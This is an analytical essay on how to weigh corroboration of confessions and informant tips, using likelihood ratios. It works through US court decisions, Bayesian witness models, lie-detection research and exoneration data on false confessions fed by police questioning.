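Likelihood ratios also show when a fact is fully consistent with a statement but does not support it. A clear judicial example is *United States v. Guihama* (2024), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Jonel Guihama, an Air Force master sergeant, at first denied ever abusing a child. After a polygraph test and more questioning, he admitted abusing two young relatives several years earlier. He said they had been asleep and noticed nothing. When investigators spoke to the relatives, neither remembered any abuse.

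The military judge counted this lack of memory as corroboration because Guihama's account would lead one to expect it. The appeals judges held that she was wrong. The children would have had nothing to remember whether the confession was true and they slept through the abuse, or it was false and there was no abuse. The lack of memory was equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio was one. For the same reason, the defence was wrong to argue that it counted against the confession.

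Prosecutors compared the missing memories to the missing wallet that had corroborated a confession of theft in *Seay*. The judges rejected the comparison for two reasons. The first was that adults normally carry wallets. This is a good reason, because it means a body is more likely to be found without a wallet if someone stole the wallet than if nobody did. The second was that abuse of the kind Guihama described is rare. But rarity affects how likely the confession was to be true before anyone looked at the evidence, not whether the missing memories support it.

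The judges also refused to count Guihama's reaction when an agent first asked whether he had ever touched a child. His mouth trembled and his eyes watered. The judges wrote that this might have been guilt, but he was sitting handcuffed in a government car just after agents had raided his home, and an innocent man might have reacted the same way. They said the reaction had several possible explanations, but that is true of nearly all evidence and is not enough reason to discount it. A better reason is that an innocent man was about as likely to react this way as a guilty one.

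They nevertheless upheld the conviction, because they accepted the evidence that Guihama had an opportunity to commit the offences. It established four things:

- He had a niece and a nephew of about the ages he gave.
- He visited their family during the period he described.
- His records showed that he had leave at times when he could have made such visits.
- The children recalled watching films with him in the living room and falling asleep there.

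According to the judges, this put him in the right place with the right children and gave him the chance to do what he described. But much of this evidence would probably have been the same if the confession had been false. An innocent uncle who visited often would have known the children's ages and how they spent their evenings. If he gave in to his questioners and made up an incident, he would naturally have set it during a visit like the ones he remembered. By the test the judges had just applied to the children's memories, most of the opportunity evidence looks almost as weak.

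The confirmation still has some value. Guihama must have had the opportunity if the confession was true, and very probably had it even if the confession was false, but a suspect under pressure might have described a visit that his leave records ruled out. Suppose this would happen in one false confession out of ten. The records would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, which moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.53. Four independent facts of that strength would move it only to 0.60, and these four are not independent, because they all describe the same family visits.

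Guihama said the earliest incident took place in Missouri in about 2011, but the family lived in Texas until 2012. The judges called such discrepancies minor, and people do misremember the dates of visits from seven years before. But if the judges disregard wrong dates and places in a confession, they should give little weight to correct ones.

The decision is easier to defend if it is read as applying a very low legal threshold. The judges described the bar for each piece of evidence as only marginally higher than the one for relevance, which requires just "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable. Opportunity evidence with a ratio of 1.1 probably meets that bar, but this doesn't mean anyone should be much more confident in the confession. Judge Maggs agreed with the outcome but didn't join the parts of the opinion about the children's memories and the emotional reaction, because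 he thought the other evidence was ample. By the likelihood test, though, those parts contain the better reasoning.

Two other kinds of evidence might have had ratios further from one. Prosecutors argued on appeal that illegal images found on Guihama's devices showed a motive. A motive is more likely if he committed the offences than if he did not, but the judges declined to use the images because nobody had offered them for that purpose at trial. The defence described hours of repetitive questioning in four places and dozens of denials. The judges did not consider this either, because Guihama's lawyers had conceded that the confession was voluntary. But even when a confession is voluntary, the way agents obtain it affects how often an innocent person would make one, and therefore how likely it is to be true.

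### Informants who are right about some things

The longest legal argument about this inference concerns tips to the police. In *Draper*, the U.S. Supreme Court inferred from a tip's confirmed details that the informant was also right about the heroin. Justice White questioned that inference in *Spinelli*, in effect pointing out that the informant might be reliable about some details and not others.

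On several days in 1965, FBI agents followed William Spinelli to an apartment house in St Louis, where one apartment had two telephones. An informant told them that Spinelli was using those telephones to take illegal bets. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that this evidence did not justify a search warrant. The tip did not explain how the informant knew about the betting, and it was so brief that it could have come from a remark overheard in a bar. The majority thought *Draper* was different because the informant in that case described Draper's clothes in minute detail, which suggested that he had a good source.

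White agreed that an informant who describes the furniture in an apartment as well as the gambling equipment has probably been inside, because people do not usually discuss other people's furniture in casual conversation. But he thought that if courts were going to follow *Draper* at all, they should have upheld the warrant for Spinelli, because a second telephone in an apartment away from home is some evidence of bookmaking, while the brisk walk in *Draper* was no evidence of heroin. He voted with the majority anyway, partly because voting the other way would have split the justices evenly.

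In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court was much more willing to draw the inference. The police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of living off drug sales and keeping more than $100,000 worth of drugs in their basement. It predicted that Sue would drive to Florida on May 3 and fly home, and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back with its trunk full of drugs. On May 5 Lance flew to West Palm Beach and went to a motel room registered to Susan Gates. The next morning he and a woman drove north. A judge issued a warrant for the house and the car, and when the couple got home the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

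Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, reasoned that an informant who is right about some things is "more probably right about other facts". He took those words from White's opinion in *Spinelli*, where White was describing an argument he doubted, but Rehnquist quoted them as a reason for upholding the warrant.

Rehnquist also had a better argument. The letter's writer predicted unusual travel plans, so he had probably learned of them from the couple or from someone close to them. A person with such access might well also know about the drugs. This argument concerns how the writer got his information, and it gives a reason to think that he was not selective. White, who agreed that the warrant was valid, preferred to rely on this point alone. He explained that corroboration matters when it suggests inside information, whether or not the conduct that the police observe is innocent.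 He explained *Draper* the same way, since the traveller there had probably chosen his clothes in advance so that an accomplice could recognise him.

Neither justice claimed that inside knowledge of the trip proved the rest. Rehnquist accepted that the writer might have learned the travel plans from a talkative neighbour or a travel agent, who would have been right about the flight while knowing nothing about drugs. He thought this did not matter because probable cause requires only a fair probability. That reasoning is reasonable for a search but would not be enough for a conviction.

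The letter also wrongly predicted that Sue would fly home. She drove back with Lance. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought this error important because the predicted trip would have kept one of them at home at all times, as if to guard something valuable, while the real one left the house empty. He also thought it less strange for a couple to drive home together than for a wife to leave a car in Florida and fly straight back. The majority replied that informants do not have to be infallible.

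The numbers used for the man from Mill Road support Stevens. Three correct predictions and one error lower the probability of an unchecked detail from 0.725 to 0.68. But those numbers assume that an unreliable writer would be right half the time, and nobody could guess half of a stranger's travel plans. If an unreliable writer would get each prediction right only one time in ten, the same record would give a 0.98 probability that the writer is reliable. The majority was right that one error mattered little when the correct predictions were so hard to guess.

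Stevens's point about the basement still holds after this calculation. The letter made one claim about drugs in the car and another about drugs in the house. The quick journey to Florida and back is some evidence of a drug run, which directly supports the claim about the car. It is much weaker evidence for the claim about the house, and people are slightly less likely to leave a house empty if there is a fortune in drugs in the basement.

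In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told the police that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment at a certain time in a certain car, drive to Dobey's Motel and have cocaine with her. Officers watched her set off and take the most direct route toward the motel, four miles with several turns, and stopped her just short of it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the confirmed predictions gave the caller's other allegations "some degree of reliability", enough for the reasonable suspicion that officers need to stop a car.

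White's opinion described *Gates* as accepting that an informant who is right about some things is "probably right about other facts". The earlier wording was "more probably right". Without "more", the claim is that the probability is high, not just that it has risen. In the model with selective speakers, a single confirmation makes the critical detail more probable, but the increase could be from 0.05 to 0.06, which would not make the speaker probably right about that detail.

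Stevens dissented again. He thought anyone who knew Vanessa White well enough to hold a grudge against her could have predicted her drive to the motel. Such a caller would describe her habits accurately but invent the cocaine.

Ten years later all nine justices refused to extend the inference to details that anyone could see. According to a brief by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an anonymous caller told the Miami police that several young black men were standing at a bus stop and that the one in a plaid-looking shirt had a gun. Officers found a young man in a plaid shirt there, searched him and found a gun. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* supported Florida and asked the justices whether promptly verifying a tip's observable details could justify such a search. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) held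 that it could not. A tip has to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", and a correct description shows only which person the caller means.

This result is right under the likelihood test. Any passer-by could have seen the shirt, so a caller who had invented the gun would have described the shirt just as accurately as one who had seen a gun. Confirming the young man's height, shoes and haircut as well would not have helped the officers determine whether he had a gun in his pocket.

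The justices divided again in *Navarette v. California* (2014), about an anonymous emergency caller who reported that a truck had run her off the road. Officers found the truck and followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop. According to FindLaw's summary, the majority trusted the caller partly because the police can trace emergency calls and people who make false ones face penalties. These reasons to think the caller was honest do not depend on confirming anything in her report. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the decision in effect abandoned the usual requirement to corroborate anonymous tips. In *Alabama v. White*, by contrast, the caller had known details about the driver's plans. A drunk driver is also less likely than a sober one to drive well for five minutes, so the officers' own observations were weak evidence against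 drunk driving, the point that mattered most.

### Agreement between witnesses

Mathematicians and philosophers have studied a related case, in which several people report the same thing. Their agreement supports what they report more strongly than the confirmed details of a single statement support its unconfirmed ones.

Suppose two witnesses answer a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. Cournot worked out how often they will agree. If each is right 80% of the time, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. When they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or about 94% of the time. If a third witness, as reliable as the second, contradicts the second, their answers cancel out and we have only the first witness's answer to rely on.

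Agreement also makes each witness more believable. In an example from *A defense of Columbo (2010)*, an introduction to probability for forensic work, witnesses report the colour of a ball drawn from a box. When a second witness confirms the first one's report, the probability that the first told the truth rises from 85% to 95%.

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) has a simple model of why this happens. Each witness is either reliable, and reports the truth, or unreliable, and answers without regard to the truth. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.10, a witness has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness would assert the claim half the time. When the witness asserts it, the probability of the claim rises to 0.25, but the probability that he is reliable falls from 0.50 to 0.17, because the claim was so unlikely. If a second, independent witness says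 the same, the probability of the claim rises to 0.50, and the probability that the first witness is reliable recovers to 0.33. A third independent witness who agrees raises the probability of the claim to 0.75. Several witnesses can therefore be believable together even if each would be hard to believe alone, because they are unlikely to have told the same improbable story by chance.

This depends on the sources being independent. If the second witness heard the story from the first, his agreement adds nothing. The details of a confession all come from one speaker, so they may fit together only because he made them fit. When the man from Mill Road describes a gap in the fence and then a van just inside it, the two details would match even if he had invented both. The padlock in the ashes, however, is evidence that did not come from him.

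Philosophers call how well a set of claims fits together its coherence. Bovens and Hartmann argue that whether to accept new information depends on both the reliability of its sources and how well it coheres with what one already believes. But their measure of coherence gives only a partial ranking, so it leaves some pairs of stories unranked. In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson showed that if independent reports have no credibility individually, their agreement gives them none. He also proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and each is somewhat credible.

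These results undermine one of the Colorado Supreme Court's grounds for trusting a confession in *LaRosa*, an officer's testimony that the story was coherent. Coherence may be a good reason to reject the idea that the defendant was delirious, but one person's coherent story does not provide the same support as agreement among several people.

The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her colleagues have studied how we should judge sources whose quality we don't know. Their paper *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares the models used by Bovens and Hartmann and by Olsson. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst witness answers at random, so his word can be useless but never counts against what he says. Olsson's approach also allows for witnesses who are wrong more often than right. The selective speaker is such a witness on the critical detail, which he gets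 right only 20% of the time. If the police knew that the man from Mill Road was selective, his claim that he lit the fire would be a reason to doubt that he did.

In *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow used simulations to compare ways of estimating a source's quality, including checking its reports against what happened and trusting it more when its reports fit what one already expects. Simulated agents that misjudged their sources often ended up with less accurate beliefs, although in some conditions they reached accurate beliefs anyway. An officer who compares the confession with the ashes is using the first method. If he already suspects the man and finds the confession convincing because it confirms his suspicion, he is using the second, and is counting his own confidence in the man's guilt as evidence of that guilt.

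## When the checked details are not a fair sample

### What random checks can show

Auditors who cannot examine every invoice examine some at random. Police could in principle do the same with a long statement. Suppose the man from Mill Road gives them 300 details, and they check 30 at random and find them all correct. If a tenth of his details were false, all 30 would be correct only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). The police can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of his details are false.

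This result requires no guess about what kind of speaker he is, but it limits only the share of false details. Nearly 30 of the 300 could still be false, and the detail about the lighter could be one of them.

Random checks are also bad at finding a single lie. If one of a statement's 20 details is false, five random checks will miss it 75% of the time, because 15 of the details go unchecked. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the police would have to check 19. These figures assume that every detail can be checked. If the speaker has lied only about something that can't be, random checks will never find the lie.

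Random selection is useful because it breaks any connection between which details the police check and which are false. If the lie were equally likely to be in any detail, the police could check the five most convenient ones and still have a 25% chance of finding it. But in real statements, speakers choose where to lie, questioners supply some of the details, and the details that are easiest to check are seldom the important ones.

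### Where speakers put their lies

The best-known judicial account of how speakers mix lies with truth is in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police stopped Reginald Harris and found cocaine in his rental car. According to Quimbee's brief of the case, Harris admitted in custody that he was transporting the drugs, but said they were for Fredel Williamson, who was travelling ahead of him in another rental car. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The judge let a federal drug agent repeat what Harris had said, and Williamson was convicted.

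The prosecution had relied on the hearsay exception for statements that damage the speaker. Justice O'Connor's opinion limited that exception to the incriminating parts of a statement, because those parts do not make the rest more credible. Harris's admission that he carried cocaine therefore did not support his claim about who owned it. O'Connor added that liars do well to surround a false claim with true ones, and that listeners find a true claim especially convincing when it incriminates the speaker.

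Harris also lost little by his admission, since the police had already found the cocaine. The admission made him sound frank, while the claim about Williamson could make him look like a mere courier. The unconfirmed theft in *Messer*, by contrast, made things worse for the man who admitted it. It helps to ask whom the unconfirmed part of a confession benefits before trusting it because other parts were confirmed.

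According to the verifiability approach in psychology, liars want to sound forthcoming but are afraid of being caught, so they avoid details that an investigator could check, such as a card payment or a meeting with a named person. In a 2014 experiment by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, participants knew in advance that someone would check their statements for such details, and truth tellers gave many more of them than liars did. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) set out to repeat this experiment in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*.

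The difference is moderate across many experiments. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis of 28 results, found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). If the numbers of details follow normal distributions, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A second meta-analysis, *The Verifiability Approach* (2021), found an effect of the same size for the ratio of checkable details, based on 18 results from 1,359 participants. Neither found that the number of uncheckable details distinguishes liars from truth tellers.

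These results warrant caution. Both meta-analyses call for more replications, and *Meta-Research Perspectives on Verbal Lie Detection* (2023) raises wider problems with how researchers look for and code signs of lying. The first meta-analysis also found a smaller effect when participants had an incentive to appear credible, and real suspects have a very strong one. But the effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi.

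An officer who counts checkable details therefore learns a little about whether a suspect is lying. If he only confirms the details the suspect gives him, he may learn less than he thinks, because a careful liar will have offered only true ones.

A liar can also offer plenty of true details if he has a real experience to describe. Vernham, Vrij and colleagues studied such a lie in *Applying the verifiability approach to deception detection in alibi witness situations*. Pairs who told the truth had completed a mission together. In the lying pairs, one person had completed the mission alone while the other committed a mock theft, and both then had to convince an interviewer that they had done the mission together. The person who went on the mission could describe it accurately and had to invent only the companion. An interviewer who checked where the mission went would find no errors. To expose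 the lie, he would have to ask what the two had done together. Roy Thielen may have lied in the same way in *Bradshaw*.

These experiments are about people who lie to hide something they did. Innocent people who confess, by contrast, know nothing about the crime, so one would expect their confessions to contain hardly any accurate detail.

### Details that come from the questioner

Known false confessions usually contain many accurate details. Garrett's *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010) examined the cases of the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. Forty had falsely confessed to rapes or murders, and Garrett obtained trial or pretrial records for 38. Law students coded the records using a protocol fixed in advance. Garrett then reviewed both the records and the coding, so his review was not blind.

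In 36 of the 38 cases, the police reported that the suspect had described specific details of the crime. In one of the other two, Freddie Peacock, a mentally disabled man, could say only "I did it, I did it." In 27 cases, officers testified that they had not told the suspect the facts. In 22, prosecutors emphasised in closing arguments that the details were not public or that they matched the crime scene.

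Five years later, Garrett (2015), in *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, added 26 false confessions from more recent exonerations. Twenty-four of them contained supposed inside information. His combined figure is 62 out of 66, or 94%. (It counts 38 of the original 40 as contaminated, two more than the first study had documented.)

Garrett's 94% contamination rate may not hold for all false confessions. The confessions in his sample had led to convictions that survived for years, and a confession with no accurate details is less likely to get that far. He also had to infer how most of the details reached the suspects. DNA showed that they were innocent, and they are unlikely to have guessed or overheard so much, so the police had probably told them. Garrett drew no conclusion about whether officers did this deliberately, but he thought most of them probably believed they were questioning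 a guilty person.

Douglas Warney's case shows how convincing such details can be. Judge Ciparick described it in *Warney v State of New York* (2011), an opinion from the state's highest court. In January 1996 police in Rochester found William Beason dead at home with 19 stab wounds. Warney telephoned them the next day to offer information. By his own later account, he had an IQ of 68 and dementia caused by AIDS. Two weeks earlier, officers had taken him to a psychiatric facility because he had been pulling fire alarms and reporting false incidents.

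Warney first blamed his cousin, then signed a confession saying that he had killed Beason alone. It contained details that the police had reportedly kept from the public:

- Beason was cooking chicken and mashed potatoes, and wearing a nightshirt with red stripes.
- The killer stabbed him about 15 or more times with a 12-inch serrated knife, cut his throat and left him face up on the bed with his eyes open.
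- The killer was wounded, cleaned the wound with a paper towel that he threw into the toilet, and put lotion on it.
- The back door and the basement door were locked.

One exchange suggests how a detail could have got into the confession. According to Garrett, Warney at first said he had stabbed Beason once. The sergeant, who knew there were many wounds, asked him how many times he had done it, and Warney raised the number to between eight and fifteen. The sergeant testified that he had not suggested any answers. But a suspect who says "once" and then hears the question again learns that his answer was wrong, even if the questioner never mentions a number.

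At the trial in 1997, the prosecutor went through the nightshirt, the chicken and the knife, and asked how Warney could have known about them if he had not been in the house. The jury convicted him of murder. In 2006 DNA from the crime scene matched another man, Eldred Johnson, whose fingerprints were also there. Johnson confessed that he had killed Beason alone and later pleaded guilty. Warney had spent more than nine years in prison.

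Warney then sued the state. Two lower courts dismissed his claim, but *Warney* let it proceed. The judges had to assume at that stage that his allegations were true, so their decision does not prove that the police fed him the details. In a concurring opinion, Judge Smith returned to the prosecutor's question of how Warney could have known these things, now that everyone knew he was innocent. The judge found it hard to imagine any answer except that the police had told Warney, in which case the corroboration was "worthless".

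Prosecutors often argued that nobody could have guessed so much. In Bruce Godschalk's case, Garrett reports, the prosecutor told the jury that this was mathematically impossible. The argument ignores the chance that the questioners supplied the details, which matters a great deal, as some invented numbers for Warney show. If an innocent man had one chance in four of guessing each of nine details, he would guess all nine about once in 262,000 attempts, so the details would seem to be overwhelming evidence of guilt. But suppose there was also one chance in ten that an innocent man who confessed had learned all nine from his questioners. At least one in ten such confessions would then contain them, and the likelihood ratio of the nine details together could not be more than ten. More details would not raise this limit, because a questioner who supplied nine could have supplied twenty. For a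 suspect as suggestible as Warney, one chance in ten may be much too low.

A fair check would also count the details that the suspect got wrong. Suspects made such errors in 28 of the 38 cases in the first study and in 50 of the 66 that Garrett had collected by 2015. Earl Washington, a mentally disabled farmhand who came within nine days of execution in Virginia, said that the murdered woman was black, that he had stabbed her a few times and that he had seen nobody else in the apartment. She was white and had dozens of stab wounds, and her two children were there. Prosecutors in these cases could dismiss the errors as deliberate lies and treat the accurate details as proof of guilt. If a judge or jury accepts that approach, nothing the suspect says can count in his favour.

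Washington's typed confession says that he removed the woman's halter top. The clothing at the scene included a sundress and no halter top, but Garrett notes that an early police report had described her as naked except for a halter top. The killer would have had no reason to make the same mistake as the police, so when a confession repeats an error from the police file, the detail probably came from the file.

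### Easy checks and hard ones

Even if the speaker is honest and the questioner careful, the details that police check may not be typical of the statement. Objects survive and neighbours notice them, so police can usually confirm a description of a room, a van or a shirt. Private acts between people, and the motives for them, often leave much less evidence. If police check 30 randomly chosen incidental details and all are correct, they can conclude that few such details are false. But they have learned nothing directly about how many claims about acts and motives are false, because they sampled none of them.

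The police could make up for this by putting more effort into the hard checks. In Garrett's cases, a detailed confession often had the opposite effect. After Jeffrey Deskovic, a teenager in New York State, incriminated himself in a classmate's murder, all investigation stopped, according to a review that the district attorney's office later commissioned. In Lafonso Rollins's case, a laboratory technician who had asked to send evidence to the FBI for DNA testing later testified that his superiors refused because the police said Rollins had confessed. According to Garrett, prosecutors at Damon Thibodeaux's trial in Louisiana made the point that investigators do not need DNA to identify the culprit when somebody has confessed.

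Some courts knew the result of the hard check and convicted anyway. In 19 of the 66 cases, DNA tests had already excluded the defendant when he was convicted. Prosecutors offered other explanations for the results. In Deskovic's case, they suggested that the semen came from a boyfriend of the victim, though nobody had made much effort to find such a person.

A DNA test in a rape case is evidence about the critical detail, who committed the crime. The test can be misleading, for example if the victim had another partner. But if the speaker may be selective, it should usually count for more than any number of correct details about rooms and clothes.

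### Recording the whole interview

A full recording shows who mentioned each detail first. The detective James Trainum, whose account Garrett cites, once obtained a false murder confession without realising it. He and his colleagues were so sure of the suspect's guilt that they showed her their evidence, and she later repeated the details to them. They had videotaped the interrogation, which was not their normal procedure at the time, and Trainum wrote that without the video they would never have known what had happened.

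Even a partial recording can reveal contamination. In the taped part of David Vasquez's interrogation in Virginia, detectives asked what he had used to tie up a murdered woman. He suggested ropes, then his belt, then a clothesline, before a detective told him to think about the Venetian blind cords. Vasquez still pleaded guilty and went to prison. A recording protects a suspect only if a lawyer or judge studies it and acts on what it shows, which is why Garrett argues that contamination should have legal consequences.

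A partial recording can also hide contamination. Twenty-two of the 38 cases in the first study had partial recordings. On Godschalk's tape, he seems to volunteer that he got into an apartment by pulling the screen off a window. But the detective's own testimony showed that he had asked Godschalk about a screen before he switched on the recorder. A jury that hears only the tape doesn't hear the questions that helped produce the confession.

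Only one of the 66 interrogations appears to have been recorded in full. The suspect, Johnny Williams, could say nothing about the crime beyond "I guess I did it." Few police departments recorded whole interrogations at the time, so the rarity of full recordings among these cases does not show that full recording prevents wrongful convictions. By 2015, fifteen states and the District of Columbia had statutes requiring police to record at least some interrogations.

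A camera in the interview room also doesn't record what the suspect learns elsewhere. In 14 of the 38 cases, police took the suspect to the crime scene, and nobody recorded those visits. One woman testified that she had changed her account of a murder after officers gave her a tour of the apartment building.

### Details that the questioner does not know

Police often protect the value of a confession by keeping some facts secret. The leading American interrogation manual, first written by Fred Inbau and John Reid, advises investigators to choose these facts early, note them in the case file and let the suspect supply them in answer to open questions. If the facts stay secret, an innocent suspect cannot have learned them from a newspaper.

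A suspect can still learn the withheld details from the officers, who know them. If they let a fact slip, the secrecy makes the confession more misleading, because the jury will hear that the public did not know it. Withheld details can also leak to the public. Eddie Joe Lloyd, who falsely confessed to a murder in Detroit, knew that the killer had left a green bottle at the scene. He later said he had overheard someone at a shop mention a bottle, and members of the search party may have known about it.

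Questioning is safer when the questioner does not know the facts, because he then cannot reveal them through a leading question or a change of tone. But courts need more than his word that he did not know them. The sergeant who questioned Dennis Brown in Louisiana swore that he had not known the colour of the victim's couch until Brown told him, yet Dennis Brown was innocent. In North Carolina, Henry McCollum and Leon Brown, two intellectually disabled half-brothers, were sentenced to death for a child's murder. One interrogator in their case testified that he had never been to the crime scene and so could not have suggested the details. Garrett points out that another interrogator was a forensic expert from the state crime laboratory who knew the scene well.

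Everyone who talks to the suspect before he gives his account would therefore have to be ignorant of the facts, and someone would have to document this, which is difficult to arrange. An officer who knows nothing about the scene will also miss contradictions that an informed officer would pursue. As a possible compromise, an uninformed officer could record the suspect's first account, and informed investigators could then question the suspect.

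One advantage of a test with several possible answers is that the odds of guessing correctly are known. Prosecutors tried something similar with Rollins, who picked one of the victims out of a series of photographs even though he was innocent and did not know her. Garrett wonders whether someone gave him a cue, perhaps without meaning to. To prevent such cues, the person running the test should not know the right answer either.

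### Facts that the police find because of the statement

Officers cannot feed a suspect a fact they do not know. If he tells them where he threw the knife and they then find it there, the match is much better evidence than an accurate description of a room they have already searched. A Texas statute generally excludes unrecorded oral statements but makes an exception for those with assertions of fact "that are found to be true". The exception protects against contamination only if it is limited to facts the police did not already know, because details that officers have fed to a suspect are usually true as well.

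The order of events can be misleading even when police seem to have found the evidence after the suspect mentioned it. In his last statement, Deskovic reportedly said he had hit his classmate with a Gatorade bottle lying on the path. Police testified that they searched the scene carefully the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap. The prosecutor told the jury that the bottle "was found there" after Deskovic mentioned it. DNA later identified the real killer, who pleaded guilty.

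Nobody has established why the cap matched the statement. Officers may have known about it before they questioned Deskovic, or it may have been ordinary litter. A discovery is most useful when the object is unusual, the suspect has said exactly where it is, and a dated record shows that nobody had found it before he spoke. A bottle cap somewhere at the scene is weaker evidence.

Even a discovery that meets all these conditions shows only that the suspect knew something. Suppose the man from Mill Road says the lighter is under a drain cover two streets from the yard, and officers who had no idea where it was find it there. They did not give him that detail, but he could have learned it by watching his brother drop the lighter there.

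## The errors each standard admits

A stricter standard keeps out more false claims, but also more true ones. The size of each effect depends on the kind of statement the police receive. The table compares four standards on five kinds of statement that the man from Mill Road might have made.

| Statement | Corpus delicti rule | Overall trustworthiness | Detail by detail | Disputed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
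| Confession to a crime that never happened (the wiring caused the fire) | Correct rejection, unless something else looks like arson | False acceptance if he knows the yard well | Correct rejection, usually | Correct rejection if he now denies it |
| False confession to a real crime (a stranger lit the fire) | False acceptance | Correct rejection if he gets details wrong, false acceptance if the police supplied them | Correct rejection, unless evidence of the crime counts as evidence about him | Correct rejection if he now denies it |
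| Mostly true account with one false critical detail (his brother lit the fire) | False acceptance | False acceptance | Correct rejection of that detail | Correct rejection of that detail, if someone disputes it |
| True account of an act that left no trace (he lit it and the evidence burned) | False rejection | Correct acceptance if the other details check out | False rejection of the act | False rejection of the act |
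| Honest account with small mistakes (he lit it, but the van was blue) | Correct acceptance if there are signs of arson | Correct acceptance if the judge tolerates errors | Correct acceptance of the confirmed parts only | Correct acceptance if evidence bears on the act |

The third and fourth kinds look the same to the police because in both, the man describes the yard accurately and nothing outside his statement shows who held the lighter. A judge who accepts the true account based on the bus, the fence, the van and the padlock will therefore accept the false one too. Only further investigation, for example into where the brother was, can distinguish them.

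Sherman Townsend's case shows how damaging the third kind can be. *April 29; National Registry* (Levy, 2026) includes it among the 2025 exonerations reproduced from the annual report of the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of overturned convictions. After a home invasion in Minneapolis, a man from the neighbourhood told the police he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house. No physical evidence connected Townsend with the crime, and the people in the house could not identify him. A court convicted him in 1998. In prison, Townsend met the witness, who said that he had committed the crime himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police. Such a witness can describe a crime accurately in every detail except who committed it.

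Unlike the other standards, the disputed-point standard protects a speaker from his own false confession only if he or his lawyer contests it. If the man from Mill Road pleads guilty to protect his brother, no point is disputed, so nobody has to look for evidence about the lighter.

### A count of 1,000 statements

Suppose the police receive 1,000 statements from the three kinds of speaker described earlier: 400 from reliable speakers, 400 from unreliable ones and 200 from selective ones. Reliable speakers are right about the critical detail 95% of the time, unreliable speakers 50% and selective speakers 20%. The critical claim is therefore true in 380 + 200 + 40 = 620 statements and false in the other 380.

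If the police accept a whole statement when four incidental details check out, they accept about 326 statements from reliable speakers, 25 from unreliable speakers and 163 from selective ones. Of these 514 statements, about 355 are right about the critical detail and 159 are wrong. The police miss another 265 true claims about that detail, mostly from unreliable speakers who happened to be right about it but got at least one incidental detail wrong.

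Now suppose the police accept a critical claim only if they find direct support for it. They find such support for 30% of the true claims and misleading support for 2% of the false ones. They then accept 186 true claims and about 8 false ones, and fail to accept 434 true ones. The detail-by-detail and disputed-point standards give the same result if the critical claim is the one in dispute.

| What the police accept | False critical claims accepted | True critical claims missed |
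|---|---|---|
| Every statement | 380 | 0 |
| Statements with at least three of the four details right | 240 | 143 |
| Statements with all four details right | 159 | 265 |
| Claims with direct support | 8 | 434 |
| Nothing | 0 | 620 |

In the second row, the police forgive one wrong detail in four. They then accept about 122 more true claims, many from honest people who misremembered something, but also 81 more false ones.

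Selective speakers make 130 of the 159 false claims that the police accept when all four details are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 speakers were selective and the rest were split equally between the other two kinds, the police would accept about 48 false claims under the same test.

How many true claims the police miss under the stricter test depends almost entirely on how often they can find direct support. If they can find it for 30% of true claims, they miss far more true claims than they would by checking four incidental details. If they could find it for more than about 57%, they would make fewer errors of both kinds by insisting on it. That rate might be realistic for a robbery in a shop with cameras, but much less so for the abuse of a child too young to testify.

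Contamination makes both tests less reliable. If questioners had let slip all four details to half of the unreliable speakers, police who checked those details would accept about 253 false claims instead of 159. Direct support is harder to contaminate because it comes from outside the statement, but an officer who already believes the confession may read too much into a burn or a phone call. If he found apparent support for 10% of false claims instead of 2%, he would accept 38 of them.

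### What exonerations reveal

The real rates are unknown, but exoneration records show that two of the errors in the first table do happen. The National Registry of Exonerations had recorded more than 3,700 exonerations between 1989 and July 2026, according to Legal Reader's *Exoneration Takes Years in Some States and Months in Others*. The registry's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 147 for 2024, 22 of which involved false confessions, and the registry has since added eleven more for that year. It had found 97 for 2025 by April 6, 2026, according to The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026), and expects that number to rise too.

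Six of the 2025 exonerations came from one false-confession case. In 1987 someone bound a man on the north side of Chicago and stabbed him more than 40 times. Six men were convicted of crimes connected with the killing, and the registry attributes the case to misconduct by a detective, Reynaldo Guevara, and his partner. DNA on the murder weapons matched none of the six, who had served more than 110 years between them. The corpus delicti rule could not have helped them because the murder was not in doubt.

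The registry also counts no-crime cases, in which a court convicted someone of a crime that never happened. The supposed crime may have been an accident, a suicide or an act of self-defence. Of the 97 exonerations in 2025, 31 (32%) were no-crime cases. Kim's *Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024 Highlight Persistent Flaws* reports a share of 35% for 2024, and Criminal Legal News reports 59% for 2022.

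Most no-crime exonerations are for drug possession, and many of those defendants were victims of corrupt officers, so these percentages don't measure the share of people who confess to imaginary crimes. In 2022, 99 of the exonerations were for drug crimes in Cook County, Illinois, where a Chicago police sergeant and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. That scandal explains much of the difference between 2022 and later years.

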